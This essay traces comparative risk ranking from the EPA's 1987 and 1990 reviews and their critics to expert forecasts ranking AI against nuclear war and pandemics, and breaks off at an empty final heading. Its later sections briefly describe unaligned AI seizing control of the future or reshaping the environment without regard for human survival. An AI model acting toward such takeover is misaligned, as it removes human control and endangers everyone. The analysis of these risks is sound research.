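# Comparative risk assessment and the ranking of AI risk against other hazards

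## How the EPA ranked 31 environmental problems in 1987

Comparative risk assessment means judging the size of several different hazards on common scales to help set priorities among them. The result is a risk ranking, which lists the hazards in order or sorts them into high, medium and low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the practice a tool of government in the 1980s, when its staff compared problems as different as radon gas in houses, pesticide residues on food and the thinning of the ozone layer. Forecasters and governments have since compared artificial intelligence with pandemics, nuclear war and natural catastrophes.

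Risk in this field usually means the probability of a stated harm, such as a person's lifetime chance of getting cancer, combined with how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The endpoint is the kind of harm that analysts count. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), a themed issue of the agency's magazine, separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific estimate, based on facts and assumptions, of the harm that exposure to a pollutant may do to health or the environment. Risk management is the decision about what to do, which also takes into account cost, technical feasibility, the law and public concern. Residual risk is the risk that remains with present controls in place.

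### An agency built around separate laws

The EPA had assessed individual pollutants for years without ever comparing its programs with one another. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, explained why in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Priority-setting at the EPA looked little like the theoretical process, in which an environmental agency would list the projects it could fund, rank them by benefit, and fund them in order until the money ran out.

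Much of the reason was legal. An executive reorganization plan created the agency in 1970, and Congress never gave it a single overarching mission, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. About a dozen statutes set out the agency's duties. Each tended to deal with one medium, such as air or water, or one class of pollutant, and a separate office developed around each statute. William Reilly, the EPA administrator, described in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) how the country saw air pollution and passed an air law, then did the same for water and toxic chemicals. About 100 congressional committees and subcommittees eventually claimed jurisdiction over some part of environmental policy.

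These laws also set different tests for decisions. Some called for an analysis of costs and benefits, while others barred the agency from considering cost, as Reilly's predecessor Lee Thomas told EPA Journal. Congress attached more detailed goals and deadlines than the agency could meet with its budget. Neither Congress nor a homeowner near a waste dump accepted the excuse that staff had been working on something more important. Inside the agency, Morgenstern added, budget rounds made small changes to each program's funding and left the much larger base alone. Established programs could defend their share with staff, outside allies and years of monitoring data, while newly discovered problems had little such support and were still mostly uncertain.

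In 1970 soot, smoke and raw sewage were the obvious priorities. By the mid-1980s the worst of that had receded, and Thomas found the agency asking whether to pay for the last five percent of control on an old problem, usually the most expensive part, or spend the same money elsewhere. Better methods for assessing cancer risk had meanwhile supplied one common unit for comparison, and staff typically calculated the cost per cancer case avoided for each proposed rule.

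### Four rankings, never added together

Thomas commissioned the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) in 1986. About 75 career managers and experts from every EPA program worked on it for around nine months. They first divided the agency's field into 31 problem areas, roughly following existing programs and statutes. For instance, abandoned hazardous-waste sites were one area and pesticide residues on food were another. The staff wanted the areas to match the decisions managers made about programs, so they did not divide the field by pollutant, source or route of exposure. The list included problems that belonged mainly to other agencies, such as consumer products, and some, such as indoor air, over which the EPA had no clear legal authority.

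The staff then formed four work groups to cover cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects, meaning losses such as poorer visibility and damage to materials. Each group produced its own ranking. Nobody combined the four rankings, since that would have required deciding how many cancer cases were as bad as a given area of damaged wetlands. All four groups assessed residual risk, the risk that remained under existing controls, because the project's purpose was to identify work still to do.

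The organizers also set aside several matters that bear on any real decision. The groups were to ignore:

- whether anyone could reduce the risk, technically or at a tolerable cost
- whether people ran the risk voluntarily, knew it well or shared it fairly
- what society gained from the activity that caused it
- whether the law or the public wanted the EPA to deal with it

Morgenstern acknowledged that leaving out controllability made the project more manageable and less threatening to participants, because a rank would not translate directly into a recommended budget. EPA's ecological work group still listed difficulty of control among its reasons for where it ranked problems, and noted that ozone depletion and global warming would need an international effort that would be very hard to obtain.

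The cancer group had the firmest method. It used estimates from earlier regulatory work, in which EPA scientists multiplied a chemical's potency by people's exposure to it. For benzene in air, the potency figure was an added lifetime cancer risk of 8.3 in a million for each microgram per cubic meter, so a million people breathing one microgram per cubic meter all their lives would develop about eight extra cancers. The agency regarded such figures as plausible upper limits, not predictions. The group sorted the problems into five categories by the expected number of cases nationwide, then ranked them within each category. Several members worried that a numbered list would look more exact than it was.

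Other health effects, which ranged from mottled teeth to death by pesticide poisoning, had no common unit. EPA's non-cancer work group scored a few representative chemicals in each area for severity, potency and exposure, and used only high, medium and low ratings. The ecological work group dropped or merged some of the 31 areas to make 22, then ranked 19 of those by how badly a stress disrupted ecosystems, how wide an area it affected, and how long recovery would take. Its "risk assessment" almost never involved probabilities. A panel of outside scientists that met through Cornell University helped the group.

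### Where judgment filled the gaps

Hazardous air pollutants show how far the rankings depended on opinion. The staff had reasonably good data on emissions, exposure and effects for some 30 of these chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or even thousands of other substances might have belonged in the same category, but there was little or no data on them. The 30 might have been a small part of a much larger problem, or they might have been the most harmful, since the agency had perhaps chosen to study the worst first. The existing data could not settle which was true. The non-cancer group estimated that the six chemicals it had examined covered less than 3 percent of the problem. Hazardous air pollutants ranked as medium or high depending on how the group extrapolated from those six, and it chose high.

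Researchers now use expert elicitation, the deliberate collection of expert judgments, where data are missing. The EPA's version was a consensus among colleagues, and gaps in the data raised some rankings and lowered others. Unstudied chemicals helped raise the ranking of hazardous air pollutants. The non-cancer group moved indoor radon from high to medium partly because it doubted its own estimate of perhaps 200 serious cases a year, and the cancer group kept ozone depletion in its second category because forecasts of future skin cancer were so uncertain. Workplace chemicals tied with radon for first place on the cancer list, although the estimate for them was about 250 cases a year, against 5,000 to 20,000 for radon. The workplace estimate covered only four of the more than 20,000 substances that workers might encounter. The cancer group warned that different members might have reached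 somewhat different conclusions, but it did not expect the ranking to change dramatically.

The problem areas also overlapped. When chemicals leach from a hazardous-waste site into groundwater that people drink, the harm could be counted under hazardous waste, drinking water, or both. On the cancer list, abandoned waste sites ranked eighth and drinking water ninth, although most of the risk from the sites reached people through contaminated groundwater. EPA staff used different methods to estimate the two risks. For drinking water, they counted contaminants that surveys had detected in public supplies, which gave roughly 400 to 1,000 cancer cases a year. For the waste sites, they extrapolated from 35 investigated sites to about 25,000, which gave just over 1,000 cases a year. If they had assigned all contaminated groundwater to drinking water, that area's estimated risk would have been higher.

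How the EPA drew the boundaries between problems could greatly affect their ranks. "Criteria" air pollutants, the common ones such as ozone and lead for which the EPA sets national standards, ranked only 22nd for cancer. The group ranking cancer risks had counted the cancer-causing particles and vapors controlled by the same rules under hazardous air pollutants, and it acknowledged that criteria pollutants would have ranked much higher under a different definition. Splitting a hazard into several entries also makes it look smaller, because its cases are divided among them. The original list had three separate entries for pesticides, which the ecologists merged into one.

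Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that choosing the categories involves value judgments that can affect the result. They recommend trying several schemes before settling on one. The EPA divided problems along program lines, which suited its managers, but it could have counted abandoned waste sites and drinking water as one problem.

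### What the rankings showed

No problem ranked relatively high on all four scales or relatively low on all four. Global warming was at the top of the ecological list, but the cancer group could not identify any cancer risk from it. Workplace chemicals and consumer products ranked high for health and low for ecology. Criteria air pollutants, ozone depletion and pesticides (excluding the risk to people who apply them) ranked relatively high on nearly all the scales.

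The staff then compared these results with the agency's own effort and with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986. The table shows where the work groups ranked some of the problems with the sharpest contrasts, along with Morgenstern's account of EPA effort and the poll results as EPA Journal printed them. It omits the welfare ranking.

| Problem area | Cancer | Other health effects | Ecology (group 1 is worst of 6) | EPA effort | Public concern |
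|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | Tied 1st | Medium | Not ranked | Low | No separate item |
| Other indoor air pollution | Tied 4th | High | Not ranked | Low | Low |
| Ozone depletion | 7th | Medium | Group 1 | Low | No separate item |
| Global warming | No risk identified | Not ranked | Group 1 | Low | Low |
| Abandoned hazardous-waste sites | 8th | Low | Group 5 | High | High |
| Active hazardous-waste sites | 13th | Low | Group 6 | High | High |
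| Underground storage tanks | 19th | Low | Group 6 | High | No separate item |

The EPA's priorities followed public opinion more closely than its staff's estimates of risk. The agency's Science Advisory Board of outside experts reached broadly the same conclusion in 1990. Some of the contrast is weaker than the summary suggests. Abandoned waste sites ranked eighth for cancer, which is not obviously low, and the cancer group noted that the risk to individuals there could be very high. The sites fell in the rankings largely because too few people live near them for the harm to show in a national total. They would have ranked differently on a scale based on the risk to the most exposed person.

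Frederick Allen, an EPA policy official who served on the task force, discussed in EPA Journal why the staff and the public ranked risks differently. Part of the gap came from information, since the staff had worked for months with data the public had never seen, and some of the results surprised even them. But the two groups had also answered different questions. The staff estimated national totals and did not consider whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or within a person's control, all of which matter to the people exposed to it. A chemical dump is an intrusion with an owner to blame, whereas indoor air pollution has diffuse and familiar sources. The poll respondents' concern also went beyond their own safety. Some 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste lay near enough to their homes to threaten their own health. GAO,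 which reprinted some of the rankings, cautioned that poll results and staff rankings were not directly comparable.

### From a ranking to advice on spending

Morgenstern described the mismatch between risk and effort as "not necessarily inappropriate". The groups had measured residual risk, meaning the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already working hard on it. Industrial and municipal water pollution was the leading example, and relaxing controls there might have let the harm return. He did not think this defense applied to hazardous and solid waste, where risks appeared low even without large past efforts. The study could therefore help identify where more work might be worthwhile, but it did not cover the effects of doing less.

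Even the case for doing more about a problem depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, the amount of risk removed by the next unit of money or effort, which the study never measured. Suppose one problem causes 5,000 cancers a year and another causes 100, and that an extra million dollars would prevent one cancer from the first and ten from the second. The money should go to the smaller problem. For this reason, critics of the approach later argued for ranking actions instead of risks.

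Morgenstern acknowledged the gap and bridged it with two assumptions. He suspected that spending in any program area brings diminishing returns, so the earliest measures achieve the most per dollar. He also assumed that the first steps in any high-risk area are extremely cost-effective in absolute terms, even where ordinary regulation would not work, because research, public education and drafting legislation are cheap ways to begin. If both assumptions hold, an extra dollar probably does more good in a high-risk area the agency has neglected than in a low-risk area where it has already spent heavily.

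His argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Even if returns decline within each program, the first dollar spent on one problem may do less good than the thousandth spent on another, because some problems may be hard to reduce from the start. Radon fits his reasoning fairly well, because officials could tell householders about the gas even though the cancer group saw little scope for conventional regulation. Global warming fits less well, because the ecologists had written that it would be difficult to control. Morgenstern said that his office had not done the supporting analysis. The cancer group recommended that the agency next review the problem areas to determine which it could do something about and whether the improvement would justify the expense.

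## The Science Advisory Board's 1990 review and the critics of risk ranking

Soon after becoming EPA administrator in 1989, William Reilly asked outside scientists to check the staff's rankings and suggest ways to reduce the largest risks. The agency's Science Advisory Board formed a committee of 39 people from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. The committee held twelve public meetings and published its conclusions in *Reducing Risk* (1990).

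### Why the committee did not rank the list again

The committee praised the EPA staff for looking beyond their own programs, but it questioned the list of 31 problem areas they had ranked. The list followed the agency's laws and offices, so it mixed pollutants (such as those in drinking water) with sources of pollution (oil spills, mining waste) and groups of exposed people (consumers, workers). Many areas covered so many substances that nobody could rigorously check their ranks. The staff had also left out some problems outside the EPA's programs, including habitat loss and the decline of genetic diversity, both of which the committee considered very serious.

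The ranking also suffered from a shortage of data, which better categories would not have fixed. The committee's health experts questioned whether anyone could yet rank risks to human health accurately, since scientists knew so little about exposure and long-term toxicity. In a 1991 debate on the report in EPA Journal, Nancy Kim, a New York State health official on the committee, said that of roughly 70,000 chemicals in commerce, fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects and about 100 had direct data from humans.

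Even a comparison of two well-known chemicals could be very uncertain. Adam Finkel, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reexamined a published estimate that a daily ration of peanut butter, which can contain the natural carcinogen aflatoxin, was 18 times as risky as a daily ration of apple juice containing Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. After allowing for some of the major uncertainties, he was 90 percent sure only that the peanut butter was between 300 times more risky and 30 times less risky. He put the chance that the apple juice was worse at one in three, but a ranking would list peanut butter first without showing that uncertainty.

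Reilly had asked for one combined health ranking and one for ecology and welfare, as far as possible. The committee's ecologists sorted problems into three groups without ranking them within each group. Its health experts named only four high-risk problems.

| Rating | Ecology and human welfare | Human health |
|---|---|---|
| High | Habitat destruction; species extinction and loss of biological diversity; ozone depletion; global climate change | Outdoor air pollution; workers' exposure to chemicals; indoor pollution, including radon; pollutants in drinking water |
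| Medium | Pesticides and herbicides; toxics, nutrients and similar pollution in surface waters; acid deposition; airborne toxics | Not rated |
| Low | Oil spills; groundwater pollution; radionuclides; acid runoff; thermal pollution | Not rated |

The two halves of the table are based on different tests. The ecologists asked how widespread each stress was, how much damage it did and how long ecosystems would take to recover. They expected their four high-risk problems to keep that ranking even with better data, because all four were regional or global in scale and slow or impossible to reverse. Oil spills ranked low because ecosystems usually recover from them. The public disagreed, and the share of Americans who called oil spills a very serious problem rose from 38 to 60 percent after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989.

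The health experts chose problems in which large populations were exposed to agents known to be harmful, and for which the evidence was strongest. They left out pesticide residues on food and chemicals in consumer products because the data on them were weaker, although nobody had judged them safe. The health list therefore partly reflects where scientists had already looked, and an administrator could not use it to decide what to cut.

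### Acting on incomplete data

The committee thought the government should sometimes act despite poor data. When the potential harm was very large and recovery would be very slow, it wanted the government to treat early action as "a kind of insurance premium". Acting early might waste some money if the danger turned out to be small, but waiting could lead to a permanent loss if the danger was real. The committee considered early action especially easy to justify when it had other benefits. Energy conservation, for example, would slow the build-up of greenhouse gases, clean the air and reduce oil imports.

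For similar reasons, the committee objected to discounting, the standard economic practice of giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. It believed that discounting the future value of natural resources led to policies that used up irreplaceable ones.

The insurance argument is a good answer to those who treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but it does not settle how much to pay. A homeowner can compare the premium with the value of the house and the known frequency of fires. The committee gave no similar rule for how likely a catastrophe must be, or how much a society should spend to guard against it. In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, his speech releasing the report, Reilly (1990) defended climate measures that made sense for other reasons, such as planting trees and phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals. He was skeptical of other countries' more ambitious carbon dioxide targets.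 Someone who accepted the insurance argument could have supported either policy, depending on how large a premium seemed reasonable.

### The largest risk or the best opportunity

The first of the committee's ten recommendations was that the EPA should pursue the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, and the fifth was that it should shift its budget toward the problems posing the greatest risks. These priorities match only when the largest risks are also the ones that a given amount of money would reduce most.

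The committee noted that budgets need not be proportional to risk, since some risks are cheap to reduce, and it wanted the agency to analyze the cost and effect of each option. Yet the budget process it suggested would begin with high-risk problems that appeared underfunded. In EPA Journal, Reilly conflated the size of a risk with the opportunity to reduce it, calling for "the most promising opportunities for reducing the most serious risks". Alvin Alm, who led the committee's work on strategy, was more careful in the same issue, writing that managers must ultimately rank the potential for reducing risk, because a moderate risk may be much cheaper to reduce than a high one.

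In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, the Harvard policy analyst Hammitt developed this point into a criticism of the whole method. Hammitt wrote that ranking risks is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for spending money where it reduces them most. That depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, or how much each additional dollar reduces risk, as the following invented figures illustrate.

| Hazard | Deaths per year | Lives the next $10 million would save | Cost per life saved |
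|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | $1 million |
| B | 600 | 4 | $2.5 million |
| C | 200 | 40 | $250,000 |

The risks rank A, B, C by size but C, A, B by lives saved per $10 million. An agency that spent $10 million on the largest risk would save 10 lives when it could have saved 40. Death totals are not enough to make the decision because they do not measure what the money would achieve. The agency does not need them either, since it could choose correctly knowing only the lives saved per $10 million.

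Spending priorities can change as the money is spent. Suppose a second $10 million for C would save 20 lives and a third only 8. The agency should then spend the first $20 million on C and the last $10 million on A, saving 70 lives in total. Spending all $30 million on A would save 30, if each $10 million there kept saving 10.

A ranking of risks can still be a fair substitute when spending reduces the large risks fastest. Hammitt suggested that this tends to happen when reducing people's exposure costs about the same for each hazard. If $10 million cut every hazard in the example by 1 percent, it would save 10 lives from A, 6 from B and 2 from C, and the two orders would match. The orders differ in the table because the same money removes 20 percent of C and less than 1 percent of B.

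As with the 1987 list, the order by size depends on how analysts group the hazards. If they divided A into two hazards of 500 deaths each, B would move into first place. Hammitt's real example was air pollution, which might rank high as a single category. If analysts separated ozone, carbon monoxide and particles, each would rank at a different place on the list, and small particles would probably rank above large ones. He saw no principle for choosing the right level of detail. A list of actions avoids most of this problem, because analysts can estimate the cost and effect of each action separately and group those with similar results.

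### What a list of actions can miss

Ranking actions takes much more information than ranking risks. Analysts must know how large the original risk is, how well each measure works, what it costs and whether it creates new risks. Researchers had done this for more than 500 life-saving measures by 1995, according to Hammitt. They could compare all of those measures by years of life saved, but the ecological problems at the top of the committee's list had no common unit.

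A list of actions also includes only measures that someone has already thought of. Finkel wanted the EPA to control small risks when the solution was cheap and to search for new ways to reduce large risks that seemed intractable. A ranking of risks can guide that search by showing where a new solution would be most valuable, so it may be more useful for setting a research budget than a regulatory one.

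Shifrin pointed out in *Not by Risk Alone*, a *Yale Law Journal* note on the EPA's research budget, that some programs need a minimum amount of money before they produce anything useful. This complicates the assumption, on which Morgenstern had relied in 1987, that the first dollars in a neglected area do the most good. The agency's 1991 request for pollution-prevention research, for example, was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant and arguably below that minimum.

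Early spending can also be worth more than its immediate results because it provides information. Hammitt imagined an untested technology for cleaning up contaminated sites that costs the same as the standard method. It has a 50 percent chance of removing all the risk and otherwise removes none, while the standard method always removes 60 percent. For a single site, the standard method is better. With two sites, it is better to try the new technology at the first, then use it at the second only if it worked. This would remove an expected 1.3 sites' worth of risk, compared with 1.2 for using the standard method at both.

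In general, if an agency has N sites, the new technology works with probability P, and the standard method removes a share V of the risk, then the trial is worthwhile when P is greater than V / (V + N(1 − V)). With ten sites and an even chance of success, the agency should try the new technology unless the standard method removes more than about 91 percent of the risk. This result assumes that the first trial shows conclusively whether the technology will work elsewhere.

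### Objections to counting expected harm

Hammitt accepted that the purpose was to reduce risk as far as the budget allowed. Donald Hornstein, a law professor, questioned that purpose in *Reclaiming Environmental Law* (1992), a normative critique of comparative risk analysis. He argued that the method was not neutral, because it treated environmental policy as a matter of minimizing expected losses and so gave too little weight to how a harm came about and who suffered it.

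The philosopher Mark Sagoff had made a similar point in EPA Journal. Lightning killed more than 200 Americans between 1987 and 1989, while terrorists killed nobody in the United States, yet people reasonably worried more about terrorism because it violated their moral principles. He thought the same applied to negligent handling of hazardous waste, which was wrong even when it did little damage, but not to radon, which occurs naturally and so involved no wrongdoing.

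Some evidence suggests that many people share this view. In a national survey that Hammitt described, the typical respondent would choose a program to reduce radon in homes over a ban on smoking at work only if the radon program saved about twice as many lives. For some pairs of programs, 30 to 40 percent of respondents preferred one even when the other would save 20 to 100 times as many people. But answers to such surveys can depend heavily on wording. Roper pollsters found that 51 percent of Americans considered "solid waste created by people's litter and trash" very serious, but only 31 percent did when the pollsters called much the same problem non-hazardous waste sites.

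Jonathan Lash, who co-chaired the 1990 committee and defended the method, conceded that the idea of risk has no meaning until people decide which harms and values to consider. The EPA committee agreed that scientific understanding should not be the only basis for policy. Lash saw comparative risk assessment as a structure for debating both the science and the values. On that view, a ranking records what a particular group concluded after stating its assumptions, and other people can reasonably reach a different order from the same data.

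### Objections to choosing among problems

Lawrie Mott of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, rejected the idea that the country had to choose among environmental problems. She warned that ranking would turn into triage, with a few problems at the top getting attention while the rest were neglected. She argued that if the EPA had too little money to deal with all of them, it should ask for more.

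Reilly replied to such worries with cost figures. Annual spending on pollution control had risen from $27 billion in 1972 to $85 billion in 1987, and he expected existing programs to cost $155 billion by 2000, all in 1986 dollars. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, added that environmental programs also competed for money with schools, AIDS research and health insurance. He argued that without a comparison, the supporters of each environmental program would press for funding separately, and often nobody would examine their claims properly.

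Graham and Reilly were right that refusing to rank problems does not remove the need to choose, since Congress sets a budget either way. But Reilly also promised that the EPA would not abandon lower-ranked problems such as hazardous waste. If the agency kept that promise, the ranking could guide mainly new spending. There was little new money to spend, as a GAO official described the EPA's budget as essentially level over the previous decade.

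Other critics wanted a different starting point. Resources for the Future held a conference on the subject in Annapolis, Maryland, in 1992, and Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the papers as *Worst Things First?* (1994). Three of the speakers offered alternatives to ranking:

- Barry Commoner, a biologist, argued for prevention. The great successes, such as the fall in lead pollution, had come from no longer using a substance, while devices to control emissions had achieved much less.
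- Robert Bullard, a sociologist, argued for environmental justice. He wanted the government to give every community equal protection and to make polluters prove that their activities were safe.
- Nicholas Ashford, a specialist in technology policy, argued for innovation. Regulators should look for industries that could change their processes and set rules strict enough to make them do it.

Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment methods, had already given a technical reason in EPA Journal for favoring prevention. Analysts can measure the risk from a pollutant that is already in the environment, but not from a chemical that a company dropped after an early laboratory test. A budget based on measured risks would therefore tend to favor cleanup over prevention. The 1990 committee had partly anticipated him by making prevention the preferred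 way to reduce risk and asking the EPA to set up a formal system for spotting new dangers. It did not explain how prevention would compete for money against problems whose risks had been measured.

Bullard's objection is harder to answer within a ranking of total harm. Hammitt compared a town where 1,000 people each face a one-in-1,000 chance of death with one where two people each face a one-in-two chance and everyone else is safe. The expected number of deaths is one in each town, so a ranking by expected deaths would treat them as equal, although most people would consider the second far less fair. Analysts could add a measure of the risk to the most exposed people, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Frank Mirer of the United Auto Workers told EPA Journal that such a choice could not be made scientifically, for example between the high risks to workers who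 apply pesticides and the small risks to everyone who eats the residues.

### What became of the method

The EPA adopted parts of the approach quickly. Henry Habicht, Reilly's deputy, reported in 1991 that each program office had written a four-year plan directed at high-risk problems, and that the agency had used these plans to guide its 1992 budget request. Three of the ten regional offices had completed their own comparisons by then. The other seven followed, as did many states, cities and Indian nations.

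The state and local projects usually included members of the public, industry and environmental groups. Hammitt believed that many of these projects were meant more to build agreement and educate people than to make spending efficient, and that this should affect how they were run. Experts ranking actions are best placed to find the most efficient use of a budget, but a project meant to build political agreement needs elected officials and citizens, who may support the same action for different reasons, such as lower risk or new jobs. A state ranking could therefore succeed politically without showing where money would save the most lives.

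President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 that he would use risk to set budgets for health and safety. Shifrin worried that this would give too much power to the White House budget office, and recommended moving the decisions to the EPA and its scientific advisers.

Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, made a broader historical criticism of quantitative risk assessment, on which many risk comparisons depend. He argued that since the early 1980s it had served mainly as a "political technology" for restraining agencies. In his account, disputes about models and uncertainty replaced political decisions, and they could continue indefinitely because more research is always possible. The EPA had been reassessing dioxin's cancer risk for more than thirty years, with estimates that differed by a factor of about a thousand. Its work on several other common chemicals also took decades.

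These delays are strong evidence against requiring a precise estimate before regulating, but weaker evidence against ranking, since the EPA staff had finished the 1987 comparison in about nine months by relying on judgment. Ranking would cause the same delays if an agency had to fully assess every hazard before acting, but the 1990 committee had rejected that requirement for the largest and least reversible harms.

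## Ranking AI by expert estimates of catastrophe

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics usually measure each hazard by the probability that it causes a stated catastrophe by a stated date. This single measure lets them rank the hazards in one list, whereas the EPA's staff had needed four. But the probabilities come mostly from expert elicitation, since catastrophes on this scale are rare or have never happened.

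### Ord's table of 2020

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He counted human extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
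| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All hazards | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI means, roughly, AI that pursues goals people would reject. Ord mainly had in mind a system that seizes control of the future. His book also discusses deliberate misuse of AI and a slow handover of power to machines. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covered those scenarios.

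Ord meant his estimates to show orders of magnitude, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put AI anywhere from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, so pandemics could be the larger risk. Nuclear war would still rank below both. MichaelA thought a factor of three was surprisingly narrow for questions like these. If the estimates could be off by a factor of ten, even the risks from AI and nuclear war could be equal.

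Ord reassessed four of the hazards in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading below the worst scenarios, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, previously 1.5–4.5°C, to 2.5–4°C. The first improvement resulted from human action, while the second showed only that the danger had always been smaller than it looked. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms treaty, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45 percent of the money for nuclear peace work. He called the picture for pandemics and AI mixed. He gave no new probabilities, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had changed much.

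His remarks on AI are the most out of date. He pointed out that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about earlier, were not inherently agents, and that their abilities might level off near the human range because they learned from human writing. Neither point is very reassuring now that companies run language models as agents on long tasks and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

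### The tournament of 2022

Ord's table records one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute collected judgments from 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years.

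Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast and for writing persuasive reasons. This gives people a motive to think hard, but it rewards them for predicting the group's forecasts, which may be wrong.

The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to 5,000 or fewer. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reported that the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The table shows the superforecasters' medians by hazard.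 Its last column divides the probability of extinction by that of catastrophe to estimate roughly how often they expected a catastrophe to kill nearly everyone.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |

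Specialists gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. They gave nuclear war 8 percent and 0.55 percent.

The pathogen figures came from a separate one-off survey, because the Forecasting Research Institute worried that discussing pathogens openly could spread dangerous information. The figures therefore did not go through the months of debate that were the tournament's main attraction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, while accepting that the forecasts may be wrong.

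Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the arguments had not materially changed either side's views after four months. Some of the remaining gap may reflect who took part and who stayed. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken the subject unusually seriously.

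Wording can matter even more. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the organizers asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the examples. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed views. Even a much smaller effect could be larger than the differences in the table.

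The order of the hazards may be more reliable than the percentages. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general. A pessimist and an optimist can differ tenfold on every hazard and still rank the hazards in the same order.

### What the first results showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared them with the forecasts and found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent. For that result and the results on three language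 model benchmarks, the average probability was 9.7 percent among superforecasters and 24.6 percent among specialists. Participants had submitted their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The same data give little reason to think the specialists were also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-run risk. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

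The AI results do undermine one assumption behind the superforecasters' low figure. The superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labor cheaply or transform the economy to a similar degree. When the organizers told them to assume that roughly this kind of AI would exist by then, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, to about 1 percent. Someone who now expects such systems well before 2070 should start from that higher figure.

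### How the endpoint changes the order

Superforecasters considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The ranking reverses because they thought an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, was much more likely than a nuclear one to cause extinction.

This fits what researchers know about nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a literature review, describes models in which smoke from a war between the United States and Russia causes famines that kill more than 5 billion people. Other models predict much less smoke, and some people survive even in the severe ones. By contrast, a highly capable AI outside human control might keep altering the environment to pursue its own goals, without regard for whether anyone survived.

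Specialists ranked AI above nuclear war for both catastrophe and extinction, so only the superforecasters' ranking differed between the two. That difference may also be out of date, because AI would have ranked first on both lists if their estimate of an AI catastrophe had quadrupled along with their estimate of extinction.

Ranking hazards by existential catastrophe, as Ord does, rather than by extinction probably puts AI further ahead, since an AI that took permanent control might leave people alive but powerless. The change does not reduce disagreement. In a later study of 22 people with opposed views, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent, a more than 160-fold difference. An official responsible for preparing hospitals and food reserves would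 find a ranking by mass death more useful, and nuclear war and pandemics are closer to AI on that ranking.

### One catastrophe in two categories

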